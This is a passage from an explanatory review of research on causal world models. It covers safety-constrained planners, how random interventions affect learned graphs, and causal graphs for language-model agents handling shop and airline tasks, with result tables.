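predicted Y = ⅓ × (genetic risk + sun exposure + symptom A + symptom B).

Cutting sun exposure by one unit would reduce Y by one unit, while reducing symptom B would not change Y. Anyone who read the weights as effects would expect a one-unit reduction in either to lower Y by a third of a unit. They would therefore choose to treat the symptom if that were cheaper.

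Nastl and Hardt's results leave open whether causal structure improves decisions. High blood pressure can help a clinic find people who have diabetes, but if it is only an effect of the disease, lowering it will not prevent diabetes. To test a system's decisions, researchers have to measure what happens after it acts.

### New actions, scarce data and the right variables

Madapathi did this in the simulated systems where a planner used learned models to avoid unsafe actions. The planner simulates six possible actions for three steps each and discards any that would push a safety variable over its limit. It then chooses the most useful remaining action, or does nothing if none is left. The safety variable has many direct and indirect causes, so the model has to predict indirect effects. A score of 0 again matches a planner with the true model, and 1 matches a planner that ignores the effects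 of its actions. The systems had either 10 or 20 variables:

| | Model with causal structure | Best model without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, action sets one | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10 variables, action sets two | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 20 variables, action sets one | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 20 variables, action sets two | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The causal model has a separate mechanism for each variable, so it can combine what it learned from actions on one variable to predict the effects of actions on two, which were absent from training. Its advantage is small in absolute terms. On the two systems with 20 variables, its single-variable actions led to violations 14.9% and 21.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% and 22.8% for the best alternative on each system.

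Some of the other models' errors were unrelated to the graph and arose because these models had to learn from data that setting a variable gives it the chosen value. When Madapathi replaced their predictions for those variables with the chosen values, one model's score for two-variable actions improved from 0.40 to 0.28. The best scores in the table all include this correction.

Causal structure also reduced the data needed for accurate predictions. On the three systems used for this comparison, the causal model predicted more accurately after 2,000 training steps than any alternative after 10,000. With only 500 steps, and without the correction, it was much better at choosing two-variable actions (0.29 against 0.48, where lower is better) but hardly better at choosing single-variable ones (0.31 against 0.32). It had not yet removed any arrows from its initial graph, which connected everything,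 so this early advantage came from having separate mechanisms and handling actions correctly, not from learning which variables affect which.

When the causal model learned its own hidden variables, it did worse than all the alternatives on single-variable actions, scoring 0.68 with 10 variables and 0.90 with 20 (lower is better). The model applied an intervention on the third observed variable, for instance, to the third hidden variable, although training had not made the two correspond. Another version had no pressure to remove arrows and was also given the outcomes that would have followed a different action. It scored 0.20 on single-variable actions in the smaller systems, better than every other model.

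An earlier version of the study reported that its causal model had 36 times fewer violations than a transformer, but Madapathi has withdrawn that claim. The model had learned a graph with no arrows, and the test involved only the direct effects of actions, for values outside the training range. When Madapathi moved the values inside that range, the transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

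The corrected study still favours the causal model, because the simulated systems follow the same kind of equations as the model does. Knowing the causal structure also solves only part of the problem. Even with the true graph, the model scored 0.24 for single-variable actions in the smaller systems, because it started from noisy observations and had learned the mechanisms imperfectly.

### Random actions or a better graph

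Madapathi's training data included a random intervention at about half of the steps. Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) varied this share in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*. They recorded simulated agents in tasks that required coordination, such as opening two doors in order or passing each other in a narrow corridor. Each agent followed an expert policy with probability 1 − σ and acted at random with probability σ. World models trained on these records learned to predict the next state.

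More random actions in the training data made the models better at predicting outcomes under hostile policies unlike the expert's, with errors up to about 100 times smaller. Models with more accurate causal graphs also predicted better, but across 1,240 trained models, this link disappeared when the researchers compared models trained with the same amount of random action (σ). The random actions were a confounder that improved both the graphs and the predictions.

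When the models had access to the whole state, a model without a graph did as well as one with a graph. The graph helped when part of the state was hidden or the layout changed, but a corrupted graph was worse than none. The choice of input variables also mattered, since removing raw distance-sensor readings reduced errors by up to a factor of 157.

Random actions become expensive as the number of agents grows. The researchers' bound on the error is proportional to

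1 / √(Nσⁿ)

for N samples and n agents. At σ = 0.5, going from two agents to four requires four times as much data for the same guarantee. Very high values of σ also made the models less reliable in altered environments.

### Language-model agents with a causal graph

*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) studies language-model agents that work with several connected systems, such as a shop's payment and delivery services. In its simulation, a hidden confounder affected both the recorded actions and their results. As the confounder grew stronger, the error of a model trained on these records rose from 0.04 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true causal structure stayed at 0.04.

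The results on practical tasks were less clear. Song and Cai's method infers which systems affect one another from repeated responses to past actions. Before the agent acts, it checks for missing prerequisites and unwanted effects, and afterwards it compares the result with its prediction. The table shows the share of tasks completed:

| | Household tasks | Shop service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
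| No world model | 41.8% | 38.1% | 18.2% |
| World model based on recorded sequences | 37.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| True causal graph supplied | 42.5% | 52.4% | 23.8% |
| Song and Cai's full method | 49.6% | 54.9% | 39.1% |

Supplying the true graph gained only one of the 134 household tasks over having no world model. It helped much more in the shop tasks, but in the airline tasks it did worse than the model based on recorded sequences. The full method did best in all three settings, though its checks and feedback could account for some of the gain. These comparisons have no confidence intervals, so Song and Cai treat them as diagnostic tests rather than precise rankings.

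A separate test on the customer-service tasks suggests that agents often fail to use causal information they already have. When agents had the true graph, highlighting the current goal raised their success rate from 45% to 75% without any change to the graph.
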